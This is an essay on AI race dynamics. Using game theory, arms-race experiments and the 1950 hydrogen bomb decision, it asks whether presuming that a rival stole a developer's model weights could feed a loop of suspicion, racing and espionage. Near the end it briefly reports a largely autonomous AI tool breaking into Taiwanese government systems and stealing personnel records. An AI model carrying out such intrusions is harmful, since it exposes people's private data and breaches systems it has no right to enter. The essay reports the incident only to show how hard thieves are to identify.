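### How much trust restraint needs

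Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions and argue that a race could provoke a war to stop the leader. It could also end with a system that nobody controls, or with the few people who control it holding power over everyone else. Both countries in the race would therefore prefer that neither built it.

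Their payoffs for one country are as follows:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 2 | 1 |

(By the usual convention, in which the row player's payoff comes first, the printed table has the two mixed outcomes the wrong way round. The payoffs here follow the accompanying argument.)

Let *q* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. A country that restrains itself can expect 10*q* points. One that races can expect 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better when 10*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, or when *q* is above 1/9 (about 11%). With these numbers, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than about 89% likely to race.

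The threshold is low because a country that restrains alone ends up only 1 point worse off than if it had raced too. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would probably think restraining alone much worse than that. If the payoff for restraining alone were −20 instead of 0, the expected payoff would be 30*q* − 20 for restraint and still 1 + *q* for racing. The threshold would then be 21/29, or about 72%.

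Presumed theft could change the payoffs enough to make a developer race, even if its opinion of its rival stays the same. A developer that thinks it is a year ahead can wait for a while even if its rival does not. One that thinks the rival has its model expects to fall behind as soon as it pauses. Suppose the developer is 60% confident that the rival will hold back. It should hold back too if it needs to be at least 11% confident to do so, but it should race if it needs to be 72% confident. If presuming theft also lowers its confidence in the rival, the developer has even more reason to race.

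Suppose the rival has stolen nothing and still has the original payoffs. It would have shown restraint if it had thought there was more than an 11% chance of the developer doing the same. When it sees the developer racing, its estimate of that chance falls to zero, so it races and gets 1 rather than showing restraint and getting 0. The developer was wrong to presume that the rival had its model and was about to use it to get ahead, but acting on that presumption has led the rival to race.

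However, the presumption cannot make racing the only sensible choice. If a developer that restrains alone loses *L* points, the threshold is (1 + *L*)/(9 + *L*), which approaches 100% as *L* grows but never reaches it. A developer that was certain its rival would restrain should therefore still restrain, however large *L* was.

Another example from Katzke and Futerman can be adapted to show how a theft could affect one country's decision. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it had put China's chance at 5%, it would have held back. A presumed theft that raised the American estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore change the decision, even if nothing in China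 had changed.

### If racing pays whatever the rival does

In a prisoner's dilemma like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, beliefs about the rival make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries will race whether or not they presume theft, so the presumption cannot cause the race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, works out when a race has this form. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands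 for the added danger of a catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, both countries do best by keeping to the baseline pace, provided each expects the other to. Once one country has accelerated, both incur *c* anyway, so the other might as well accelerate too.

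Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2 points. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 5, the game is an assurance game, and the threshold is the gain divided by *c*, or 2/5. Each country should then keep to the baseline pace if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so. Presumed theft can therefore start a race only between countries that take the danger of racing seriously, because countries that do not will race anyway.

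The model does not fit presumed theft very well. Both countries have the same information, so it cannot represent a developer that presumes a theft and a rival that knows there was none. It also begins with an even contest, whereas a developer that thinks it is ahead would give itself more than a 50% chance. And if the country that comes second can copy the winner's AI model, *B* rises and there is less to gain from being first. With *B* at 6 instead of 2, the threshold in the example falls from 40% to 20%. Abraham and colleagues mention that such a second-mover advantage could change their results.

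They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. The countries can agree to keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the countries do better at the baseline pace in the meantime, but they must be able to detect cheating. A false alarm would also start a permanent race. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, the countries would have only a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. A developer that treated presumed theft as proof of cheating would make false alarms more common.

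Analysts can make a similar mistake when they choose which game to study. Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015) describes how the American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling first assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to coexist peacefully, which would suggest an assurance game. He then decided that the prisoner's dilemma was a more accurate model because the stakes were so high and each side's intentions so uncertain. Amadae objects that this choice made it seem normal for people who want only security to prefer exploiting a cooperative opponent.

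The objection is a good one, because a government that doubts its rival has reason to expect less restraint from it, but the doubt does not change how the government would respond if the rival did hold back. If the government plans as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race even against a rival that would have held back, and the rival will then have to race too.

### How a small chance of hostility can spread

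Two governments that both prefer peace can arm even if each thinks the other is very probably peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed how a chain of reasoning can lead them to do so before either has acted.

In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that builds incurs a cost, which can include political or moral reluctance as well as money. The cost varies between players, and each knows only its own. A player that does not build while the other does loses *d*. A player that builds alone gets a small bonus, *m*. The hostile players are those whose cost is below *m*, and they will build regardless of what the other does. All the others would rather nobody built, but would build if they were sure the other side was going to.

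If a player thinks the other will build with probability *p*, it should build when its own cost is below (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*. Suppose that *d* is 10, *m* is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that 5% of players are hostile. A 5% chance of facing new weapons makes a player build if its cost is below 0.88, which is true of 11% of players. But each player can work this out about the other, so the chance of facing new weapons is at least 11%. More players then build, and the figure rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both sides build, even though there is about a 90% chance that neither is hostile.

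Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens, however rare hostile players are, as long as, for every cost level, the share of players with costs below it, multiplied by *d*, is at least as great as that level. The chain stops if too few players have intermediate costs. Suppose 5% are hostile, another 5% have slightly higher costs, and the remaining 90% have costs between 6 and 8. A 10% chance of facing new weapons justifies a cost of up to about 1.4. None of the remaining 90% has a cost that low, so no more than 10% of players arm.

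Presumed theft could restart the chain by raising *d*, the loss from holding back when the other side builds. If both sides came to think this loss was 60 instead of 10, a 10% chance of facing new weapons would justify building at a cost of up to about 6.4. Some of the reluctant players would then build, and soon all of them would.

If only the developer's side held this presumption, the effect would be much smaller. Its chance of building would rise from 10% to 26%, which is not enough to make a reluctant rival build too. This goes beyond Baliga and Sjöström's model, which gives both sides the same *d*. A presumption held by only one country may therefore do limited damage while neither can see what the other is doing. That may change once the rival sees the developer speed up, because it no longer has to guess whether the developer is building.

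In the same model, talking can prevent the race, even though the messages are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. Before choosing whether to build, each player sends either a friendly message or a tough one. Hostile players send the friendly message because they hope the other side will not build. The most reluctant players also send it, but sincerely. Players in between send the tough message because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both messages are tough, neither side builds, and if only one is tough, both build. If both are friendly, only hostile players build.

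Talk of this kind works because the players between the few hostile ones and the many reluctant ones have identified themselves. Fear spread from the hostile players to the reluctant ones through this middle group, so it stops spreading once the group is identified. When hostile players are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero. Such talk would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would build regardless of what anyone said.

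### When the loop grows and when it dies out

The loop has three links, and its growth depends on the product of their strengths. Suppose that one unit of extra suspicion produces 0.8 units of extra racing, one unit of racing produces 0.9 units of extra espionage, and one unit of espionage produces 0.5 units of further suspicion. Each pass round the loop then adds 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.36, units of suspicion for every unit added on the pass before. If suspicion first rises by 10 units, the loop adds 3.6 more on the first pass, then 1.3, then 0.5, and the total increase settles at about 15.6 units, or about 1.6 times the original shock.

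More generally, a product *g* multiplies a lasting shock by 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is between −1 and 1. At 1 or above, each turn adds at least as much as the one before, and suspicion keeps growing.

| Strength of the three links | Product | What an initial rise of 10 units becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.36 | 15.6 |
| 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.07 | 10.8 |
| 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.08 | Grows without limit |
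| −0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 | −0.36 | 7.4 |

In the last row, presumed theft makes the developer slow down, for any of the reasons it might spend on security instead of speed. The loop then reduces the original suspicion. Other links could also be negative. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) found that when players dislike risk, toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other only if losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, toughness makes the other side more cautious.

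Nobody has measured the strength of these links for AI developers. The link from espionage to suspicion should be weak among people who reason well, because if nearly every rival would steal, even a proven theft is little evidence that a rival is hostile. Since the strengths multiply, one weak link keeps the effect of the whole loop small. But people who infer hostility from presumed theft, and then theft from that hostility, are in a shorter loop that needs neither racing nor spying.

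A runaway loop would also meet limits that the arithmetic leaves out. A developer that already uses all its chips cannot race much harder, and an intelligence agency has only so many skilled hackers. Each turn takes time, since a developer has to build a better model and a rival has to find a way to steal it. If a turn took a year and the product were 1.08, the amount that each turn adds would take about nine years to double.

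Once suspicion reaches 15.6 units, it stays there as long as nobody can refute the presumption of theft. If someone could, suspicion would fall to 5.6 units after one turn and 2.0 after two.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, described arms races in much the same way. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two countries. His equations for how fast they change are

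d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* and *h* are standing grievances (this *g* is unrelated to the product above). The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and otherwise it grows without limit. Dividing both sides by *ab* gives the same condition as before, that the product of the two reaction strengths, *k*/*a* and *l*/*b*, must be below 1. If each strength is 0.6, the product is again 0.36, and a grievance on one side leads that side to arm about 1.6 times as much as it would if the other did not respond.

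A presumed theft that nobody can refute works like a grievance in Richardson's model. It raises the level at which the race settles, but is not part of the condition that determines whether it settles. A grievance can therefore start a runaway race only if the two countries already react too strongly to each other, or if the grievance makes them more sensitive to each other's moves.

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that the countries in Richardson's models make no choices. They respond to each other by a fixed rule without considering where it leads. In Fearon's own model, states choose whether to arm and whether to attack. One possible outcome is that two equal states stop building once they have enough weapons that neither could gain a sufficient advantage from a sudden increase. Richardson's condition is therefore better as a warning than as a forecast, since governments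 that can see a runaway race coming have reason to change the rule they are following.

### Experiments on arming out of fear

Laboratory experiments show that people will arm against each other even when nobody can profit from it. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), pairs of people played 13 rounds of a game for Australian dollars. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between $1.70 and $3.40 from a lottery, could spend $1 on a "rocket" (called a token in the instructions), and could spend $1.50 to strike the other player. In the last round, players decided only whether to strike.

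A player with more rockets than the other could strike safely. The victim lost all earlier lottery winnings, earned only a tenth of any later ones and could not strike back. If both had the same number, a strike ruined them both, and a player with fewer rockets who tried to strike ruined only themselves. Striking brought the attacker no money and rockets had no other use, so players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would have bought no rockets and never struck. Buying a rocket in every round cost $12, out of lottery winnings of about $20 to $41.

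The experiment had four versions. In the basic one, each player could see how many rockets the other had. In the second, the other's rockets were hidden, and players struck much less often but did not spend significantly less on their own rockets. In the third, one player began with half a rocket more than the other, so they could never be equal, and strikes became much more common. In the last, players earned their money by bargaining with each other, which made strikes less likely but did not necessarily reduce spending on rockets.

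The version with hidden rockets is the closest to presumed theft, because a developer cannot see what its rival has. It suggests that uncertainty about a rival's strength can discourage attacks but do little to slow the race. However, players in that version knew they were uncertain, whereas a developer that presumes theft thinks it knows what its rival has. If it assumes that its rival has caught up, it may behave more like a player with as many rockets as the opponent, who has good reason not to strike but may keep buying to avoid falling behind.

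Abbink and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Abbink and de Haan, in which players could not arm but could strike first to protect themselves. Striking brought no money in that game either, yet up to 80% of participants struck. Some pairs still built enough trust to leave each other alone.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tests how well peaceful players can overcome distrust. It uses a model by Kydd in which some players are peaceful and others hostile, and no player knows which kind it faces. If two peaceful players cooperate, each gets 2 points. A peaceful player who cooperates alone loses 1 point, and one who defects alone gets 1. If both defect, they get nothing. In a single round, a peaceful player should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will.

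The game has two rounds, and the first is for lower stakes. In the model, peaceful players can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start, if the first-round stakes are low enough for a peaceful player to risk cooperating but high enough to tempt a hostile one to defect. In the laboratory, cooperation was most effective at these intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. But participants cooperated significantly less than predicted, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, though in theory it should not have mattered. A presumption that lowers trust could therefore do more lasting harm than the model implies.

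Arming does not always make people more hostile. *The Costs of Conflict* describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose how much to spend on arms and then whether to cooperate or fight. In some versions, more arms made a fight more destructive, and cooperation was nearly a third higher in those than in versions where the damage did not depend on arms. If AI developers or their governments thought that racing would make a conflict much more destructive, racing might make them more careful with each other.

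Most participants in experiments like these are university students, who play for small sums and face no consequences afterwards. In a survey of about fifteen conflict experiments, Abbink acknowledges that the artificial setting may weaken the results as evidence about the outside world. But laboratory researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether players can see each other's weapons, and measure its effect, which historians cannot do with the Cold War.

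The experiments are most convincing as evidence that sensible people will sometimes arm or attack with nothing to gain. Students did both in a neutrally worded game with a few dollars at stake, so greed is not necessary. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often governments would do the same. Officials have advisers, intelligence reports and years of experience with the other side, all of which might correct a mistaken fear. But they also have far more to lose if they trust the wrong rival, which might make the fear stronger. An 80% rate of first strikes in a laboratory therefore can't be used to estimate the strength of any link in the loop.

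## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950 as a test case

In January 1950, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had known the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and two American generals reasoned that the Soviets might already have one. Six weeks after the confession, President Truman ordered an all-out effort to build the weapon. Few historical cases are closer to the loop's first link, in which a belief about what a rival has stolen leads to faster development.

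An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb or whether one was possible.

### The first directive

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most people had expected. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, traced what happened next in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon soon joined him.

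The AEC's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, all hoped the world could avoid the weapon, and the commissioners split three to two against it. But on 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. Two days later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, recommended giving the bomb the highest priority and estimated a better than even chance that it could be built.

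Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Bundy, he asked whether the Russians could build it. They all nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs had signed his confession in London. Fuchs was a German-born communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946. British and American intelligence identified him in 1949 from decrypted Soviet cables. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he confessed after several interviews with a British investigator who had led him to believe he could keep his job.

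Historians disagree about whether Fuchs's confession affected Truman's decision on 31 January. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, says that Truman heard about it a few days before the meeting, and lists it with the Soviet test and the communist victory in China among the bad news that made him want to look tough. Bundy thought the confession came too late to matter. The dates favour Bundy, because Truman had already said by 19 January, eight days before Fuchs signed anything, that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". The confession may have made Truman more comfortable with his choice, but the main argument for the bomb was that the Soviets could build one, and that argument did not depend on a theft.

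Espionage may still have influenced the first directive in a way Truman could not have known about. If spies sped up the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, they also sped up the American debate that followed it.

The directive was fairly cautious. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, now in the President's Secretary's Files, Truman told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* said only that the commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons of all kinds, including this one.

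### The Loper memorandum and the second directive

Fuchs's arrest in early February made the Soviet programme look much more advanced. By 8 February a New Zealand newspaper, the Wanganui Chronicle, had published *RUSSIA SAID TO HAVE MADE THREE HYDROGEN BOMBS, EXPLODED ONE* (1950), which also quoted an expert who thought this unlikely. American intelligence agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet atomic bomb meant for the risk of war. After the CIA circulated a draft on 10 February, the other agencies' comments showed that they would not agree soon, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

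That month two generals who dealt with nuclear weapons, Herbert Loper and Kenneth Nichols, wrote what became known as the Loper memorandum, a report on the consequences of Fuchs's spying. They used what Fuchs might have passed on to estimate how far the Soviets might have got. The Soviet Union had tested only one atomic bomb by then, but according to WordDisk's *Herbert Loper*, the generals concluded that its stockpile and production capacity could well be "equal or actually superior to our own", and that it might develop a hydrogen bomb or might already have one.

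Each step in this reasoning was possible, but the conclusion depended on all of them. Fuchs could have brought the Soviets close to a hydrogen bomb only if the ideas he gave them were sound, the Soviets put a large effort into them soon afterwards, and that effort went about as well as it could. If each of these conditions independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three was one in eight.

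A worst-case estimate can still help a government plan for what it might have to survive. It is a poor guide to what the rival has probably done, but at a frightening time a reader could easily mistake the worst case for the likely one.

In early March Truman issued a second, secret directive, this time for an all-out effort. The evidence that Fuchs influenced this directive is much stronger than for the first. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, a history based partly on newly declassified papers, wrote that his exposure "definitely influenced" it, and The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) agrees. The order of events also fits, since Truman had asked for a feasibility study in January and the most important new information by March was about Fuchs. Other pressures remained, and people who had wanted a crash programme since October would have kept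 asking for one whatever Fuchs had done, but his case probably gave them the support they needed to get it then.

Work at Los Alamos did speed up. In March 1950 most of the staff began working a six-day week and kept it up through 1951. In May the AEC decided to build two reactors to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed to need.

Officials still presumed that the Soviets had caught up. In 1952 Foster, the acting defence secretary, argued for a further expansion in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. He told the secretary of state and the head of the AEC that the United States "can only assume" that the Russians "may be as far along as we are". By then American scientists had a new design that Fuchs had never seen.

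### What Fuchs had given away

Fuchs's information on the atomic bomb was valuable. He and another spy gave the Soviets the American design for a plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied it for their 1949 test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that having a second source reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American trick. This mattered a great deal to the programme's leaders, who had reason to think they would be executed if the test failed.

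Estimates vary of how much time this saved. Hirsch and Mathews credit Fuchs's information with saving one or perhaps two years, a little less than Holloway's dates imply for all the spying. Gordin doubts that any time was saved. All of these views depend on guessing how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies.

The hydrogen bomb was different because the Americans had no working design to steal in 1946. Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos that April on the Super, as the proposed bomb was called, and left for Britain in June. The design he knew was essentially a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat part of the deuterium until its atoms fused, and the heat from that fusion would ignite the rest.

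Within months of Truman's directives, American scientists had found two serious faults:

1. **The fuel would not light.** Fusing deuterium takes hundreds of millions of degrees, more than an atomic bomb could supply. Tritium fuses at a lower temperature and could serve as kindling, but the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the bomb would need enormous amounts of it. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.
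2. **The fire would not spread.** Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi found that the burning deuterium would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

In early 1951, Ulam and Teller came up with the design that worked, which used the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong. If the Russians had started from Fuchs's information, he wrote, it "must have led to the same failure".

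Bethe was not a neutral witness. He wrote partly to rebut Teller's complaint that the programme had moved too slowly, and he wanted to show that Fuchs had not given the bomb away. But Teller later wrote that Ulam's calculations had proved the early ideas wrong, so the two agreed on this point. Hirsch and Mathews went further and called the hydrogen bomb secrets that Fuchs knew "worse than worthless". They were writing in 1990, mostly from American documents and interviews, which are much better evidence of what Fuchs had seen than of how Soviet scientists interpreted it.

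The Americans could have learned much of this before committing. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the data for the decisive calculations were already available, and the physicist Richard Garwin said that scientists could also have made the key measurements earlier. That August, Teller and Wheeler (1950) acknowledged in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* that nobody had known whether the weapon was feasible when the government decided to intensify the work. A few months of calculation would have shown Truman that the stolen design was probably worth very little. The Soviets could still have had a better one, but Fuchs's espionage would no longer have been the reason to think so.

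The haste had some benefit. Some of the people who found the faults in the old design also found the new one, and they might have taken longer without the urgency and money the directives brought. But Bethe attributed the discovery to a series of accidents and thought the earlier results would have led nearly every scientist to give up.

### What the Soviets may have learned from American tests

The United States tested the new design on 1 November 1952, in an explosion code-named Mike. Hirsch and Mathews argue that this test may have given the Soviets the secret that Fuchs could not have given them.

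A hydrogen bomb that compresses its fuel produces a very dense burst of neutrons. Heavy atoms in the bomb absorb many of these neutrons at once and turn into isotopes that do not occur in nature. Winds carry the debris around the world, and a skilled scientist can infer the compression from the mixture of isotopes in it. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris.

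Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, tried to have the test postponed. He and Oppenheimer expected the Soviets to learn from it. Bush had good reason to think so, because he had headed the panel that reviewed debris from the Soviet atomic test of 1949, and that debris had revealed much about the kind of bomb the Soviets had built.

Britain provides the best evidence that debris could reveal the design. Bethe said British scientists had told him they got the idea from debris that the Americans had shared with them from a 1955 Soviet test. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the debris from Mike and build their own bomb, which matches the gap between Mike and the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1955. The timing is weaker evidence, because the United States took only 33 months to get from Truman's first directive to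 Mike without any debris to study, so an independent Soviet effort could easily have taken three years as well.

Hirsch told The New York Times that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of his country's hydrogen bomb, had denied that fallout taught the Soviets how to build it. Sakharov did say, according to Hirsch, that they took great interest in the fallout. Sakharov was in a much better position to know than Bethe, who admitted that he could not prove his view. But Sakharov also had some reason to protect his colleagues' claim to the invention, and his answer reached the newspaper second-hand. The debris could have helped the Soviets, but nobody has shown that it did.

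If airborne debris from the test did help the Soviets, the people who pushed hardest for an early test revealed more about the hydrogen bomb than the spy whose betrayal they cited. This is a version of the loop's second link, since racing produced something worth collecting, although the Soviets would have needed only air filters and a favourable wind to get it.

### Whether the loop closed

The decision would be a full example of the security dilemma if American haste had made the Soviets race or spy harder than they otherwise would have. That haste probably did not start the Soviet programme. Bundy found that Stalin's government decided to pursue a hydrogen bomb during the same months as Truman's, or quite possibly earlier, and he found no evidence that it hesitated. Soviet scientists knew of the idea from their own work, from Fuchs and from occasional American public statements. If the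 Soviets were going to build the weapon anyway, the American belief that they were building it was correct but not self-fulfilling.

Bundy's finding has limits. The Soviet accounts he had in 1982 did not date the Soviet decision, and a government can hide its doubts from historians as well as from its enemies. Fear of an American hydrogen bomb could also have driven the Soviets before Truman ordered anything, because Fuchs had told them that the Americans were interested in one. In that case, the spying would have increased Soviet fear, and the race would have stemmed partly from the 1946 conference.

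American haste may also have sped up the Soviet programme. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, thought it very probable that the Soviets would have got their hydrogen bomb much later if the United States had not tested one, because the Mike test spurred them on and its fallout may have helped them. If he was right, the Americans sped up a slow race that they had not started.

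York also worked out what the United States would have risked by waiting. He supposed that it did nothing until August 1953, when the Soviets tested their first thermonuclear device, which Bethe did not count as a true hydrogen bomb. If the Americans had then taken the same 33 months they actually took, they would have tested their own bomb in the spring of 1956, soon after the first full Soviet one. Meanwhile, they would have had a far larger stockpile of atomic bombs. This suggests that the all-out effort added much less safety than its supporters believed. Strauss disagreed, arguing that the United States might not have had time to catch up after a Soviet success.

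Bundy accepted York's technical argument but rejected its politics, because no president could have escaped severe blame if he had held back and the Soviets had then seemed to break through. This pressure did not depend on whether the worst-case estimate was right. It would have been just as strong if everyone in the White House had privately thought Fuchs's information was useless, as long as the public believed otherwise.

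Nobody tried the best test of whether the Soviets would have held back, which Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi had suggested in October 1949. They proposed inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They pointed out that the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect the tests that any such bomb would need. Truman never studied the idea, and as far as Bundy could tell, neither did Secretary of State Acheson. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, but he complained that Truman had asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb, and that the answer left Truman to choose between racing and falling behind.

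The atomic bomb shows another way a mistaken presumption can do harm. President Roosevelt made it a priority partly because he had, in Bundy's words, a "false fear" of what Hitler was trying to do. Germany was not close to a bomb, and American haste did not bring Germany any closer. But the Manhattan Project created something worth stealing, and the Soviet Union, then an ally, stole from it. Similarly, an AI developer that races against one rival can make espionage more attractive to another.

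### How far the case applies to AI

In 1950 the theft was real, and Fuchs had confessed to it. Investigators knew when he had worked at Los Alamos and could find out which meetings he had attended, so they could set limits on what he had passed on. A developer that only presumes a theft has no known thief to investigate, so it cannot rule out that everything was taken. Loper and Nichols produced an alarming estimate even with a confession to work from. A developer without one could well produce a more alarming estimate, with less reason to believe it.

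The second difference makes the worst case more plausible for AI. Fuchs gave the Soviets ideas, and they needed factories, materials and years of work to turn even the good ones into a bomb. An AI developer whose weights were stolen could not take comfort, as Bethe did, in thinking that the thief had copied a design that must fail, since the developer already knows that the model works. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel for the theft of research ideas, because many of those also turn out to be wrong and the thief has to use computing power to find out which.

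The hydrogen bomb also had only one customer, the government. In the United States, the president could decide whether to build it, and a government laboratory changed its working week after he ordered an all-out effort. AI companies set their own pace and sell mostly to the public, so a presumed theft might change their plans less than it changed Truman's. A government that presumed a theft could still push them to work faster by offering money, contracts or relief from safety rules. It would be working through several competing companies, each with commercial reasons to welcome that help.

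## Breaking the loop with better information

A developer that presumes theft lacks two facts: whether anyone took its weights, and how far its rival has got. Either could interrupt the loop. If nobody took the weights, the presumption is wrong. If the rival is still far behind, the developer has less reason to hurry even if someone did take them. Better detection, intelligence on the rival and agreed inspections could each supply part of the answer:

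| Source of evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of theft at home | That someone copied the weights, and roughly when | Who has the copy, whether they can use it, and whether other thefts left no trace |
| Intelligence on the rival | What its models can do, or that it holds the stolen file | Projects that the spies missed |
| Agreed inspection | How many chips the rival has at declared sites, and how it uses them | Undeclared sites, and a file small enough to hide anywhere |

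### Looking for a theft

The best proof of theft would be a copy of the model in the rival's possession. Light retraining changes a model's weights only slightly, so an expert who could compare the two developers' weights would probably recognise a stolen model. A distilled model would not match, because its weights come from its own training. But the comparison requires the rival's weights, and a guilty rival could hand over those of a different model.

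Without the copy, a developer has to rely on its alarms, and a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing was stolen unless the developer knows how often the alarms would catch a thief. It could find out by staging thefts. If its testers try to take a dummy file 20 times and the security staff catch them 18 times, the developer has about a 90% chance of catching similar thieves. Its chance of catching a foreign intelligence service is probably lower.

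Skilled intruders can also operate for years. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of hackers at a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and the US Justice Department seized its internet domains that August. Investigators may have noticed the group long before they acted, but a victim that relied on them for a public announcement could have waited eight years.

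More sensitive alarms produce more false positives. Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is 2%, and an alarm catches 90% of thefts but also sounds in 10% of the years without one. When it sounds, the chance that a theft occurred is only about 16%. A developer that treated every alarm as proof would still usually be presuming a theft that had not happened.

Confirming a theft may not identify the thief. In July 2026 a largely autonomous AI tool broke into Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, the Israeli firm that studied the attack could not tell which AI model had run it, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source. A developer in that position would know its weights had been stolen but might still have to presume who had them.

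A government's spies might find out more about whether a rival has stolen a company's model, but the rival might mistake their intrusion for an attack. The spies might also not tell the company what they learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that a state that publishes evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect. A company might therefore keep presuming that its model was stolen when its own government has good reason to doubt it.

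Intelligence agencies can make the same presumption. US agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman report that the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, and that the lack of direct evidence surprised no one because Iraq was good at hiding things. The agencies were right that finding nothing proved little, but it also gave them no new reason to think Iraq was guilty.

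### Letting rivals see each other's models

In the online debate that produced the example of countries X and Y, one participant argued that better security could make a race worse, because a country that cannot steal its rival's model cannot find out how good it is and may fear the worst. The participant guessed that it would be best for the major powers to have access to one another's models.

In the argument's example, two rivals are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. That possibility alarms each of them enough to invest more in development. Each sees the other's investment and responds with more of its own, so the race escalates although neither wanted it to.

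A example with illustrative numbers shows why each country might do extra development. Suppose a country would lose 100 points by being well behind and unprepared, and that enough extra development to prevent this would use up 20. A 30% risk of being in that position is an expected loss of 30 points, so each country does the extra development. If both could see that they were level, both could avoid losing the 20 points.

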